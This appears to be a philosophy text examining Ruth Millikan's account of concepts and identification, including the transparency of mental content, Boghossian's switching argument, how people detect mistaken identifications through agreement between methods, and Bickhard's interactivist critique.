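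Ryder and colleagues report Antony's general complaint that Millikan has mistaken what concepts are for. Antony argues that concepts let us think about things, and that recognising things is only one use of them. Antony also sees a behaviourist bias in an account that starts from an ability. Millikan agrees that concepts are for thinking and says this is why she ties them to inference. Her reply is fair but limited. A machine that only sorted oranges from lemons wouldn't meet her criterion, because it wouldn't combine what it learned about an orange on one occasion with what it learned about the same orange on another.

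One could call such an ability knowledge because Ben's success isn't luck, experience can improve it, and he relies on it in everything else he does with the thought. But the ability doesn't include a way of telling when it has failed. Millikan says explicitly that someone can have an ability without being able to recognise the conditions in which it will fail. She couldn't recognise them herself when she met the second Dr Peters.

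## Whether a thinker can tell that two of its thoughts share a content

When Millikan mistook the second Dr Peters for the first, she could not have discovered her error by thinking further. Many philosophers have nevertheless held the thesis of transparency of content, that a thinker can't be wrong about whether two of her present thoughts have the same content. On this view, Ben may be wrong about where Alice is, but he can always tell by reflection whether he is having the same thought twice or two different ones.

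### What the thesis claims

Michael Dummett stated a version for language. He held that anyone who attaches a meaning to each of two words must know whether the two meanings are the same. Silva (2020), in *A tese da transparência do sentido segundo Frege e Dummett*, traces the idea back to Frege and reports the complaint that Dummett said little about why he believed it. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, states the thesis for thoughts in two parts:

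- Sameness: if two of a thinker's thoughts have the same content, she must be able to know a priori that they do.
- Difference: if two of her thoughts have different contents, she must be able to know a priori that they do.

"A priori" here means without outer experience, so the thinker may use introspection. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian limits the thesis to thoughts the thinker is having now, and to thinkers whose introspection is working normally. So it is no objection that people forget what they were thinking last week.

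Whether the thesis is true depends partly on what counts as the same content. In an example of Kripke's, Peter hears Paderewski play the piano and believes that Paderewski is a great musician. Later he hears a politician called Paderewski speak at a rally. Peter thinks no politician could be a great musician, so he believes that this Paderewski isn't one. The pianist and the politician are the same man. If the content of a name is just the person it names, Peter has contradicted himself and can't find this out by reflection. Frege's view avoids this result because it counts ways of thinking about a thing, which he called senses, as part of content. Two senses are different if a rational person could accept a thought containing one while rejecting the matching thought containing the other. By this test, Peter's two thoughts about Paderewski differ in content, so he hasn't contradicted himself.

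If senses are combined with externalism, a thinker can again be unable to tell that two of his thoughts share a content. Tyler Burge argued that someone who defers to other speakers can share their concept even if he badly misunderstands it. Boghossian, following Brian Loar, describes a boy who learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and accepts that all chats have tails. He then visits English cousins who own a tailless Manx cat, and accepts that not all cats have tails. On Burge's view, both beliefs involve the same concept and so contradict each other, but the boy could discover this only by learning more about French or about cats.

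### Whether knowing a content requires comparing it

In 1994 Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguished knowing what one is thinking from comparative knowledge of content, which is knowing whether two of one's thoughts have the same content. They argued that externalism threatens only the second. Goldberg (1995), in *Transparency as Avowability*, instead treats both as parts of one doctrine, that thinkers know the content of each thought immediately and can tell apart thoughts with different contents.

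Knowing the contents of two thoughts separately doesn't amount to comparing them, however good the knowledge is. If Oscar knows that one thought is about water and that another is about water, he may infer that they are about the same thing. But water is the middle term of this inference, so it works only if he takes the water in his first piece of knowledge to be the water in his second, which is what he was trying to find out. Since containment lets Oscar know what he is thinking without making any comparison, Falvey and Owens seem to be right that he can know what each thought is about without knowing whether the two share a content.

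Still, Oscar needs comparative knowledge to check his reasoning, because the critical reasoning Burge appealed to usually depends on whether two beliefs share some content. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, points out that Burge regards a person's reasons as rational relations between mental states. Sorgiovanni argues that on Burge's views a slow switch could leave someone unable to know these relations, which conflicts with the ordinary picture of self-knowledge. Oscar would then know each of his beliefs but not how they bear on one another.

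### The argument from inference

Boghossian's argument from inference uses the version of the switching story in which Oscar (Boghossian calls him Peter) keeps his old concept of water and gains a new one. On Earth, Oscar once saw the singer Pavarotti floating on a lake. Years later on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ, he remembers this and reasons as follows.

1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
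2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

The argument equivocates on "water". In the first premise, Oscar is thinking about the liquid around him, so "water" means XYZ. The second premise comes from a memory of Earth, so "water" means H2O there. The argument is valid only if "water", its middle term, has the same content in both premises. The conclusion happens to be true, but it doesn't follow. Boghossian also gives an example with a false conclusion. Oscar remembers a lake on Earth, looks at one on Twin Earth, and thinks that there was water in that lake, there is water in this one, and so there is water in both. Each premise is true, but neither liquid is in both lakes.

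Oscar can't discover the fallacy by reflection, because his two thoughts of "water" seem to him to be the same. Boghossian presents the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

1. A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
2. Oscar can't avoid this fallacy by reflection alone.
3. Oscar is fully rational.

Externalism seems to imply the second claim. The third is hard to deny, since all that Oscar lacks is some information about his travels.

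The first claim matters because it helps separate bad reasoning from bad information. Suppose somebody secretly removes a woman's brain, keeps it alive in a vat and feeds it the experiences of an ordinary day. She is wrong about almost everything around her, but she would be irrational to believe that she was in a vat. We judge her reasoning by how she uses the information she has. Someone who believes that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O doesn't may not know that water is H2O, whereas someone who believes that water does and doesn't boil at 100 degrees has reasoned badly. Boghossian argues that we may lose this distinction if people need information about the outside world to find out which mistake they have made.

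An externalist could leave some thoughts out when judging whether people are rational. We already do this in some cases. Someone can see the same apple twice and believe of it both that it is wholesome and that it isn't, without being irrational. Boghossian (2014), in *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*, accepts that an externalist could treat beliefs involving names in the same way. But if we also left out beliefs involving general terms such as "water", there would be hardly any reasoning left to judge.

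Some externalists deny that Oscar equivocates. Michael Tye argued that a new concept of water replaces the old one, so Oscar never has both. Boghossian finds this implausible. Burge allows that Oscar has both, but argues that memory preserves content from one step of reasoning to the next, so "water" has the same content throughout. Oscar's inference about the two lakes would then be valid but have a false premise, and his only mistake would be about the lakes. The objection is that the content would depend on which premise he thinks of first. That is odd, but perhaps no odder than "she" referring to whichever woman the speaker has just mentioned.

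### Empty, redundant and equivocal thoughts

Millikan accepts that content isn't transparent. She describes three ways in which thoughts can fail without the thinker being able to tell by reflection.

| Failure | Example | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: the thought isn't about anything | "Bilious", as people once applied it to a temperament | Inferences go smoothly but have no subject matter |
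| Redundant: two thoughts are about one thing | Ben's thoughts of Alice and of the mayor, who is Alice | The thinker misses valid conclusions and may contradict himself |
| Equivocal: one thought is about two things | Millikan's thought of Dr Peters and his identical twin | The thinker draws conclusions that don't follow |

Suppose one Dr Peters says on Monday that he is moving house, and the other says on Tuesday that he has given up meat. Millikan would conclude that somebody is moving house and has given up meat. Her premises would be true and her conclusion false, as with the two lakes, but nobody would call her irrational. She says such confusions are very common, and that she mixes up some of her new students every year.

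She replies to the switching story that philosophers have assumed, without argument, that thoughts about different objects must be different thoughts. She believes a consistent externalist should deny this and say that Oscar's one concept of water has become equivocal. If Oscar believes he had the same thought on Earth, he is wrong, because his old thought wasn't equivocal, but his mistake is no stranger than hers about Dr Peters. On this account, the content of "water" doesn't change between Oscar's premises, because the concept was already equivocal before he began to reason.

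A remark of Boghossian's seems to support Millikan, though he doesn't make it for this purpose. Someone who has two concepts can normally combine them in a question. For example, anyone with concepts of coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond. Oscar can't deliberately use his two supposed concepts to ask whether one liquid is the other, because he doesn't know that he has two. Boghossian wonders whether this means that people can have concepts they can't fully use, or that Oscar doesn't have both concepts after all. If Millikan is right, Oscar has only one concept.

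The man with two cousins called Vinnie is a problem for Millikan's account, because each of his remarks seemed to be about one particular cousin. It is also unclear whether an equivocal thought is true. If Oscar's "water" covers both liquids, his belief that there is water in both lakes might be true and his inference might be valid, but if the belief requires the same liquid in each lake, it is false. Millikan's account explains how Oscar becomes confused better than it explains what his thoughts about the lakes represent.

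### Adding a premise about identity

Another way to defend Oscar's rationality is to say that his reasoning is valid once we include something he takes for granted. Boghossian discusses an example of Robert Stalnaker's in which John sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another, and mistakes them for a single ship. John thinks that this ship is an aircraft carrier and that this ship is British, and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker suggests adding the false premise that this ship is that one. John needn't have thought about it, because people often take things for granted just by failing to consider that they might be false.

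If we could add such premises freely, we could excuse any bad reasoning. Stalnaker seems to add one in John's case because John would understand the claim that this ship is an aircraft carrier and that one isn't. But Oscar has only one word for both liquids, so he would hear a contradiction if told that the stuff in front of him was "water and not water". He could come to understand the claim after enough teaching, but that doesn't mean he takes its denial for granted now. Likewise, someone who gives an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem isn't presupposing a conjecture she has never heard of, even if the proof depends on it and a teacher could persuade her to accept it.

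Even if Oscar did think the extra premise, it would start the same regress as Ben's extra belief about Sam.

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye suggested instead that Oscar is rational because he reasonably believes that his two uses of "water" express the same concept. Boghossian objects that such a belief requires the concept of a concept and a public language, which many thinkers who could be in Oscar's situation don't have. The belief would also have to be rational, and if it rested on an inference, Oscar would need a further belief that the inference was a good one, and so on. Each of these beliefs would also be made of concepts, whose sameness would again be in question.

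Sainsbury and Tye accepted these criticisms and suggested instead that a thinker can treat two uses of a concept as the same without believing that they are. If the second premise said that Pavarotti once floated on "it" instead of "water", Oscar would regard the argument as unchanged, which would show that he was treating the two uses as the same. Boghossian has some sympathy with this but asks when such treatment is rational, because careless people do it too. He mentions a television pundit who praised self-reliance by saying that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him.

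A natural answer is that the pundit would have noticed his contradiction with a little thought, while Oscar could think for years without finding his fallacy. Boghossian rejects this answer because it assumes the point in dispute, that concepts can be the same or different without the thinker being able to tell. His objection seems too strict. He already accepts that this happens with names, and there we can easily distinguish Peter, who didn't know that the pianist was a politician, from somebody who wasn't paying attention. He would need to explain why we can't draw the same distinction for "water".

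### What lets people reason with confidence

Giving up externalism would be the most direct solution. Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, reports that Boghossian once suggested that externalism wouldn't be viable unless someone resolved its conflict with transparency. Boghossian describes an alternative on which we individuate thoughts narrowly, by something like their inner form, and call an inference valid if it has the right form. Oscar's inference would then be valid without a further premise about identity, but so would the inference about the lakes, which leads him from truths to a falsehood. One could say that a narrowly valid inference preserves truth as long as its terms keep the same reference, but Oscar can't check by reflection whether they do. Boghossian doesn't claim that this approach is free of problems, and he agrees that transparency challenges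 every theory of concepts.

Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria accept that Oscar reasons badly, and say that being rational, like being moral, can depend on luck. De Sá Pereira also accepts that reasoning isn't transparent, and holds that only logical and formal abilities are in the head. These views avoid a regress, but they don't explain why people are usually entitled to reason without checking their terms. It also seems harsh to call Oscar irrational for missing something he had no way of knowing.

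Millikan thinks we depend on experience to reason well. According to Struble, she and John Campbell both hold that our justification for treating two thoughts as having the same content is empirical. This doesn't require identity premises, since for Millikan pairing isn't a judgement. Experience can improve an ability without supplying a premise each time someone uses it, just as a cook can benefit from years of practice without thinking about them. This account is convincing when Ben recognises Alice in the street, but less so when he goes through a short argument about Sam in a few seconds. It is hard to see what experience he needs there to know that he hasn't changed the subject.

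Other philosophers think that some sameness is built into the thinking itself. Campbell called it "trading on identity" when someone moves directly from "Sam is tall" and "Sam is bald" to "somebody is both tall and bald", without a premise that Sam is Sam. Kit Fine argued that two thoughts can represent their object as the same, and that we can't recover this relation between the thoughts from the content of each one separately. François Recanati describes the mind as keeping files on objects. A thinker who puts two pieces of information in one file thereby treats them as about one thing. Boghossian quotes Laura Schroeter's similar observation that when someone thinks that Bush smirks and that Bush swaggers, and concludes that somebody does both, it doesn't strike the thinker as an open question whether the two thoughts are about the same man.

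These accounts describe ordinary reasoning well. They explain why Ben can reason without wondering whether the Sam in his second premise is the Sam in his first. However, two thoughts can seem to be about the same man when they aren't. Millikan would have put everything she heard from both Dr Peterses in one file. Recanati holds that mental files are transparent, but Ball disputes this in *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files*. Even if people could always tell when they were using the same file, they would know only how their own minds had arranged the information, not whether it all came from the same person.

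Struble proposes that reason and the world both help fix content. By reasoning in a certain way, a thinker can give two representations the function of having the same content, but whether they do also depends on how they are connected to the thinker's surroundings. Suppose somebody secretly replaces all tigers with "tiggers", a different species that looks and behaves exactly the same. A man who thinks about both species may then confuse them in his reasoning. He has related the thoughts in the right way, but their different causes have given them different contents. Struble calls content "translucent", meaning that a rational thinker can avoid equivocation by thought alone in any normal situation, but may equivocate in an abnormal one if there is no evidence that something is wrong.

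Struble's proposal explains the most. Ben can rely on his two thoughts of Sam without adding a premise, because his reasoning already gives them the function of being about one man. He also doesn't need evidence that they fulfill this function before he relies on them. Oscar can be rational even though his inference fails, because the failure comes from his surroundings. The proposal also fits what is right in the accounts of Campbell, Fine and Recanati, because it explains why sameness seems to be built in without implying that the thoughts must be about the same thing.

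Struble thinks that equivocations that reasoning couldn't have prevented occur only in very abnormal situations, but much depends on what "normal" means. Millikan thinks that equivocation is common, and mentions her students as an example. If "normal" means usual, her experience counts against Struble, unless she could have avoided those mistakes by thinking more carefully. If it describes the conditions in which thoughts perform their function, as when we say that a heart normally pumps, Struble's claim could be true even if those conditions were often absent. But then Ben couldn't infer from it how often his confidence is justified. He would have to learn from experience which of his thoughts are likely to confuse one person with another.

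## How mistaken identifications can be discovered

Ben can learn from experience whom he tends to confuse only if he can discover his mistakes. Suppose he takes a stranger on the pavement for Alice. He can't compare his thought of Alice directly with Alice herself, so he has to rely on other representations of her. He might call Alice's name and notice that the woman doesn't turn round, but that is another perception, and it is weak evidence because Alice might not have heard him.

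Millikan thinks people can still have good evidence that they are identifying things correctly. Their dealings with those things may succeed, and different ways of making the same judgement may agree.

### Success in action

In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan asks the reader to imagine living with a person called Bret and a dog called Rover. You and Rover can each recognise Bret in many ways. Rover can do it by smell, for example, and you can do it by signature. Millikan here calls such an ability a "unicept", which corresponds to what her 2017 book calls a unitracker.

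Such an ability should bring together only signals that come from the same thing, so evolution or learning must have somehow favoured abilities that do this. Millikan's first suggestion is that this happened through use. Rover has to handle cats and rabbits differently, because a cat may turn and scratch him while a rabbit dives into the brush. If he kept confusing them, what he learned from chasing one would not work with the other. His success with both is evidence that he can tell them apart. He can also follow a moving cat with his eyes and has a built-in tendency to treat it as the same cat throughout, which teaches him how one animal looks from different sides.

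Millikan uses the term "practical unicepts" for abilities that natural selection or practical learning has tested in this way. They cover only things that matter to what an animal does. She suspects that nonhuman animals have only this kind, and cites the psychologist Merlin Donald, who found in 1991 that apes use signs only when the reward is present or very close. She adds that experimenters who study animal learning always reward the animal for doing what they want. This practice is weak evidence for her view, because experimenters who always give rewards won't find out what animals learn without them. Millikan says these questions are empirical.

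Practice also tests only the distinctions that affect action. If Rover chases two rabbits on different days and takes them for the same rabbit, he will never find out, because he chases both the same way.

An action can also fail when the identification was right. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that agents can fail because they choose unsuitable means or because something unexpected happens, such as a meteor hitting the Earth. In one of their examples, a dog searches the garden for a bone that its owner has taken away. The dog is wrong about where the bone is, but it may have recognised the garden and the hiding place correctly.

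### Agreement between methods

People want to know what Napoleon did after Elba, how tall various mountains are and whether anyone can square the circle. They will probably never use most of this knowledge, so they can't test the concepts involved by seeing whether their actions succeed. Millikan calls these concepts, or the abilities behind them, theoretical unicepts, and thinks only humans have them.

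Millikan proposes that we test our ways of recognising things by making the same judgement by several methods. If a tile is square, it should look square from different positions, feel square, and have diagonals of equal length. Davidson held that a person could confirm these ways of recognising things only through agreement with other speakers. Millikan replies that agreement among one person's own judgements is evidence of the same kind. For her, other people's testimony is one more method.

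Suppose you melt what you take to be the same substance several times, and measure its temperature with thermometers that use alcohol, mercury, gas and a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. If you always get the same result, you have evidence that you are recognising the same substance each time and that the four instruments measure one real quantity. By contrast, no real quantity would make instruments agree on the pressure of caloric, the fluid that chemists once believed heat to be. The experiment tests your concepts of the substance and of temperature together, because every judgement uses more than one concept. If the results varied, either the thermometers or your recognition of the substance might be at fault.

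You don't need to know how any of the thermometers work. Millikan observes that most people who buy thermometers don't know this, and argues that their concept of temperature is no less well grounded than a scientist's. Someone may have used a theory to design or repair an instrument, but the instrument could be reliable even if the theory were false. Millikan can therefore avoid the holist view that experience tests only whole theories, which would imply that nobody could be confident of any one concept until science was finished.

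Millikan's three kinds of defective concept should each leave different evidence. An empty concept tends to have few independent ways of applying it. An equivocal concept leads to contradictions that depend on how the thinker makes the judgement. With a redundant pair, the two supposed objects repeatedly share properties and never have conflicting ones. Ben might notice, for example, that whenever Alice is in Washington, the mayor is there too.

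### Why conflict needs negation

Agreement between methods is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Two thermometers in one liquid sometimes give different readings, and a scale may give different weights for the same object a minute apart. Even perception can conflict with itself. Someone who stares at a waterfall for a minute and then looks at a stationary object will see it as both moving and still.

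A system can notice a conflict between two representations only if it treats them as incompatible. If you recognise an apple by touch in the dark, you don't see that it is red, but you have no evidence that it isn't. To judge that it isn't red, you have to see that it is green, say, and treat the two colours as excluding each other. Likewise, readings of 40 and 43 degrees conflict only for a system that takes both to be about the same liquid at the same time, and takes one temperature to rule out the other. The system also has to know which properties should stay constant. A cat can be long in the morning and round in the afternoon, but a lump of gold should keep the same density, so representations that give it different densities conflict.

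Millikan concludes that theoretical unicepts require representations with a subject and a predicate that the thinker can negate. (A honeybee's dance can indicate where there is nectar, but no dance indicates where there isn't any.) She speculates that humans developed such representations together with language. A system that has them can find a conflict among its representations before acting on any of them.

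Discovering a mistaken identification may not require a general form of negation. An alarm wired to two thermometers could sound whenever their readings differ by more than two degrees, but it would detect disagreements only between those two thermometers. Negation is far more flexible, because someone who can think "that isn't Alice" can set that thought against any evidence that it is her, including kinds nobody anticipated.

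### How much agreement is worth

Suppose one of ten people has come into the room, and Ben can identify them by face or by voice. Each method is right 90% of the time. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other nine people, and the two methods make their mistakes independently.

1. Both methods are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
2. Both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In one ninth of these cases they pick the same wrong person, which has probability 0.01 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.0011.
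3. So they agree with probability 0.81 + 0.0011 = 0.8111.
4. Given that they agree, they are right with probability 0.81 ÷ 0.8111 ≈ 0.9986, or about 99.9%.

When the two methods agreed, Ben would be wrong once in 730 times, compared with once in ten if he used either method alone. Much of this improvement comes from the number of possible wrong answers. If only two people could have come in, the methods would always give the same wrong answer when both were mistaken, and an answer they agreed on would be right 98.8% of the time.

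Now suppose something occasionally misleads both methods in the same way. The visitor might have a relative who looks and sounds like one of the other nine people, or Ben might expect to see somebody so strongly that he sees and hears them. In the table, each method is still right 90% of the time overall, and errors without a shared cause remain independent.

| How often a shared cause gives both methods the same wrong answer | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
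|---|---|---|
| Never | 81.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% of the time | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| 5% of the time | 90.3% | 94.4% |
| 10% of the time, which accounts for all their errors | 100% | 90% |

If the methods share an error even one time in a hundred, Ben is nearly ten times as likely to be wrong when they agree. In the last row, the second method adds nothing. As shared errors become more common, the methods agree more often, but their agreement is less informative. A system that trusted its methods because they usually agreed might therefore be relying on one method twice.

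This is what went wrong with the two Dr Peterses. The twins' faces matched because they shared their genes, and their names matched because they shared a family, so checking one against the other didn't help Millikan. The four thermometers are better evidence because they work in different ways, but they could share an error too. If a factory had marked all four scales by copying one faulty thermometer, they would all give the same wrong reading, but they would still be responding to one real quantity. Agreement can therefore support the concept of temperature even when each judgement of temperature is wrong, and Millikan's argument is mainly about concepts.

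### Whether agreement is more than coherence

If a thinker can only compare representations with each other, agreement between them might seem to show that they are consistent but not that they are true. A novel, for example, can be consistent without being true.

A novelist makes the chapters of a novel fit together, but nobody makes the readings of the mercury and metal-strip thermometers agree. Each thermometer responds to the liquid separately, so their constant agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if they weren't responding to something in common. Millikan's examples of illusions support this, since they show that logic doesn't guarantee agreement between ways of perceiving and that we learn of it from experience.

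A critic could reply that agreement is strong evidence only if the methods are independent, and that Ben would need more evidence to know that they are. Millikan would answer that she is explaining how we make our concepts clear, not how we can know that we have succeeded. People can breathe properly without knowing anything about the atmosphere. In the same way, if Ben's methods are in fact independent, he will usually be right when they agree, whether or not he has thought about their independence. Millikan accepts that this wouldn't convince a determined sceptic, and that humans may be capable of errors they could never correct by reasoning.

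Oscar will identify the liquid on Twin Earth as water with every everyday method he has, until he uses one that can tell H2O from XYZ. Agreement between methods therefore tests a concept only against differences that at least one of them can detect. It gives Oscar good reason to think that his concept isn't empty, but much less reason to think that it isn't equivocal.

Krystyna Bielecka makes coherence central to her theory of error. In *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), she complains that Millikan, Dretske and Jerry Fodor allow for error but don't explain how a system could detect it. This is a little unfair to Millikan, given what she says about thermometers, but her theory of content doesn't require a system to be able to detect its errors. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Coherence as a guide to truth?", 2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book, argues that cases in which the pursuit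 of coherence seems to produce false representations are only apparent counterexamples, and that coherence can still serve as a basis for "epistemic hygiene". The comparison with hygiene is a good one, because checking for coherence prevents many errors but not all of them. For example, Millikan's beliefs about Dr Peters were perfectly coherent until he denied the conversation.

### Bickhard on encodings

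The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard believes that most theories of representation, including Millikan's, make it impossible for a system to discover its own errors. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter "s". This is useful because dots can be sent along a telegraph wire, but it works only for people who already know the letters, the dots and the connection between them. Bickhard (2008) argues in *The interactivist model* that the same is true of natural signals. The number of neutrinos that a detector in a mine counts carries information about fusion in the sun, but only for physicists who know how the two are connected.

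Activity in the optic nerve doesn't indicate what it corresponds to. When Ben looks at a table, the activity corresponds to the light in front of his eyes, the surface of the table, the table as it was yesterday, the tree it came from and the sunlight that fed the tree. Someone who could already represent these things might pick one as the content, but that ability is what the theory was meant to explain. Bickhard concludes that encodings get their content from other representations, so some representations must get their content in another way.

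He then requires any theory of representation to allow for "system-detectable error", meaning that a system can at least sometimes detect that its own representations are wrong. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Animals learn from their mistakes, so they must sometimes be able to register that they have made one.
2. If causes or evolutionary history determine what a state represents, an animal could detect an error only by comparing what the state is supposed to represent with what is actually there.
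3. The animal has no access to those causes or that history. A frog knows nothing about the evolution of frogs.
4. Even if it did, it could find out what is actually there only by representing it, and it would then have to check that representation too.
5. So these theories imply that animals can't learn from their mistakes, and they must be false.

Sceptics have long used the fourth step to argue that nobody can detect their own errors. Bickhard argues instead that animals obviously learn, so there must be some other way of detecting errors.

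### Anticipations that can fail

Bickhard thinks that content comes from anticipating how an interaction will go. His simplest example is a bacterium described by the psychologist Donald Campbell. It keeps swimming while it is moving towards more sugar, but if it is moving towards less, it tumbles briefly before swimming again. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive only in certain surroundings, so when it swims, it presupposes that it is in such surroundings. This presupposition can be false, and the bacterium doesn't need to represent sugar to make it.

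A frog is more complicated, because it may have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes over. It has to keep track of what it could do before it chooses. Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* explains how a mechanism could do this without already representing anything. Certain activity in the frog's visual system marks the tongue-flicking routine as available and marks the internal state in which the routine should end. If the frog runs the routine and ends up in a different state, the mismatch is inside the frog, where other processes can use it. The visual activity only puts the frog in contact with its surroundings. According to Bickhard, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly.

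The bacterium is a doubtful example of this. It responds when swimming stops bringing it more sugar. But if a useless chemical had the same effect on its sensors as sugar, the bacterium would swim towards that chemical and might starve without anything inside it registering a mistake. Bielecka and Miłkowski think that such simple tracking can succeed or fail without any representation.

Fodor remarks that frogs have no way at all of telling flies from pellets. If he is right, a frog can't find out that it has snapped at the wrong thing. On Bickhard's account, a frog that swallows a pellet may or may not have made an error it can detect, depending on which internal state it anticipated. If it anticipated only the feeling of swallowing something, nothing went wrong. If it anticipated being fed, it may register the failure later, when things other than the pellet could also explain it.

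### Whether Millikan's theory fails the test

Bickhard's argument against Millikan depends on its second step, that an animal could detect an error only by knowing what its state is supposed to represent. The thermometer example suggests that this is wrong. If two thermometers give different readings, Ben can tell that at least one is faulty without knowing what gives his thoughts about temperature their content. Similarly, Bickhard's own frog registers that a flick has failed without having access to the conditions in the world that would have made it succeed, which he describes as implicit. A frog that can detect errors this way could do so just as well if evolution had determined what its states represent.

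*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* combines a theory of content based on biological function, like Millikan's, with mechanisms that detect errors by checking for coherence. In a system with such mechanisms, whether a representation is true can affect what the system does next. It is still disputed whether a state must belong to such a system to be a representation at all. Bickhard says it must, because he thinks a state can represent something for a system only if it can be true or false for that system.

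Making content accessible to the system also has a drawback in Bickhard's theory. He accepts that an interactive representation doesn't uniquely specify what it represents and regards this as a strength, but it makes the theory less attractive as an account of thoughts about particular people. Bickhard, following Jean Piaget, suggests that a child represents a toy block through a network of things she can do with it, such as turning it over, dropping it or fetching it from the toy box. Ben might likewise represent Alice through a network of anticipations about how she will look, answer and behave. But if her twin would fulfil all the same anticipations, it is unclear why his thought is about Alice and not her twin. On Bickhard's theory, Ben would then have no mistake to discover when he greets the twin, whereas on Millikan's theory he has made one even if he never finds out.

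### Which representation was wrong

Bickhard agrees that a failed interaction shows only that at least one of its presuppositions was false. If a frog flicks its tongue and catches nothing, the fly may have moved, the frog may have misjudged the distance, or there may never have been a fly. Bickhard's *Interactivism* describes these presuppositions as implicit and without any definite limit, so the frog can't go through a list of them.

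He answers that learning works by variation and selection. An organism tries new ways of setting up its anticipations and drops the ones that fail, so it can improve without diagnosing any particular mistake. This is a reasonable account of how a frog might get better at catching flies, but it doesn't help Ben much with the woman on the pavement, because he wants to know whether he was wrong this time.

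Predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, has a similar difficulty. According to Pain and Mann (2024), the brain updates its models of the world using prediction error, the difference between the predicted and the actual input. But a single error is usually compatible with several changes to a model. If the woman's voice is lower than Ben predicted, he could conclude that she isn't Alice or that Alice has a cold.

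When two methods disagree, a third can help show which one is wrong. Suppose Ben adds a third independent method to the two in the calculation, and two of the three pick one person while the other picks somebody else. The two that agree are then right about 98.7% of the time. Like the original calculation, this figure assumes that the methods are independent.

Millikan applies similar reasoning to a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which a necktie looks green under electric light and blue in daylight. The shopkeeper wonders whether electricity changes the colour of the tie. Millikan replies that the shopkeeper has no evidence of such a change unless he can observe it in some other way. He would do better to conclude that electric light makes colours hard to judge, and he can then correct for this with other ties.

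Bielecka and Miłkowski make a related distinction between simple feedback, which can adjust a system without being sensitive to what its model represents, and checking the model against several sources of feedback. Ben needs to do the second. When the woman doesn't turn round, he can walk closer and look at her face. If neither her face nor her voice matches Alice's, he should stop blaming traffic noise for her not turning round. If she is Alice's twin, he will have to ask her about something only Alice would know.

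## What simple organisms need in order to use their own representations

Ben can walk up to the woman on the pavement and ask her a question, but a frog has no similar way to find out what its visual signals are about. It still catches plenty of flies, because some representations can guide behaviour without the animal having to connect them with any others. A honeybee that flew home by a map would have to make such connections.

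### Describing and directing at once

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan distinguishes directive representations, which show what to do, from descriptive ones, which show what is the case. She borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopping list and an inventory contain the same words. If the groceries don't match the shopping list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if they don't match the inventory, the inventory is wrong. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive. Ben's belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard won't make him do anything unless he combines it with a desire to stay dry.

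Simpler representations can describe and direct at the same time. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call's function is to bring them over to eat, so it directs them. It can do this only if there is food where she is, so it also describes something, roughly "here's food now". The chicks presumably respond directly, going wherever the hen has found food, without forming a belief about the food, recalling that they want to eat and then drawing a conclusion. A pushmi-pullyu representation is therefore more primitive than a belief or a desire, and not just a combination of the two.

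The frog's fly signal also works this way. When a fly passes, cells in the optic nerve fire, and the timing and place of the firing correspond both to where the fly is and to where the tongue should go. According to Millikan's *Some Different Ways to Think*, the frog can't inhibit this reflex, so it snaps even when it is full.

In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan rejects translating the frog's signal as "there's a fly here now" or "quick, snap here now". Somebody who can say that there is a fly here can also say that there isn't one, or that there is a cat here, or that there was a fish on Tuesday. The frog's signal can vary only in when and where it occurs. The frog also has no other representation of that fly that it needs to pair with this one. It only needs to snap in the right direction.

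Two signals can work together without the animal having to identify anything. For the first few days of its life, a rat pup sucks whenever a nipple touches its face, but after that it sucks only when it is hungry. Hunger then works like a switch that controls whether the touch leads to sucking. The hunger signal is about the pup's need for food and the touch signal is about a nipple, so the pup doesn't have to treat them as being about the same thing. Millikan thinks that an animal with many such switches could behave very flexibly if each action tended to bring it to a place where it could perceive its next opportunity, though she wouldn't say that such an animal thinks.

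She illustrates this with a story about a snake. In the version in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), the snake strikes at a mouse by sight, follows the dying mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch to start swallowing there. It can't use a different sense for any of these tasks. *Some Different Ways to Think* assigns the senses differently and says the story is largely apocryphal. But such a snake is possible, and it would perceive something to strike, then something to follow, then something to swallow, without grasping that these were all the same mouse.

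The snake would still get to eat, because the animal at the end of the trail is normally the one it bit. But it couldn't use what it learned through one sense to correct another. Seeing the mouse run behind a rock wouldn't help it when the scent trail divided. Millikan points out that giving the snake several senses for each task wouldn't solve the problem, because it might still treat the tasks as unrelated.

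### Joining a map to the world

A bee that remembers only the routes it has flown can follow them home, but it can't tell whether there is a shorter way across country. For that it would need a map of how places lie relative to one another. Millikan believes bees have such maps, and *Some Different Ways to Think* cites work by James and Carol Gould and by Randy Gallistel as excellent evidence. The evidence is more disputed than the paper suggests, but her argument about what a map requires doesn't depend on it.

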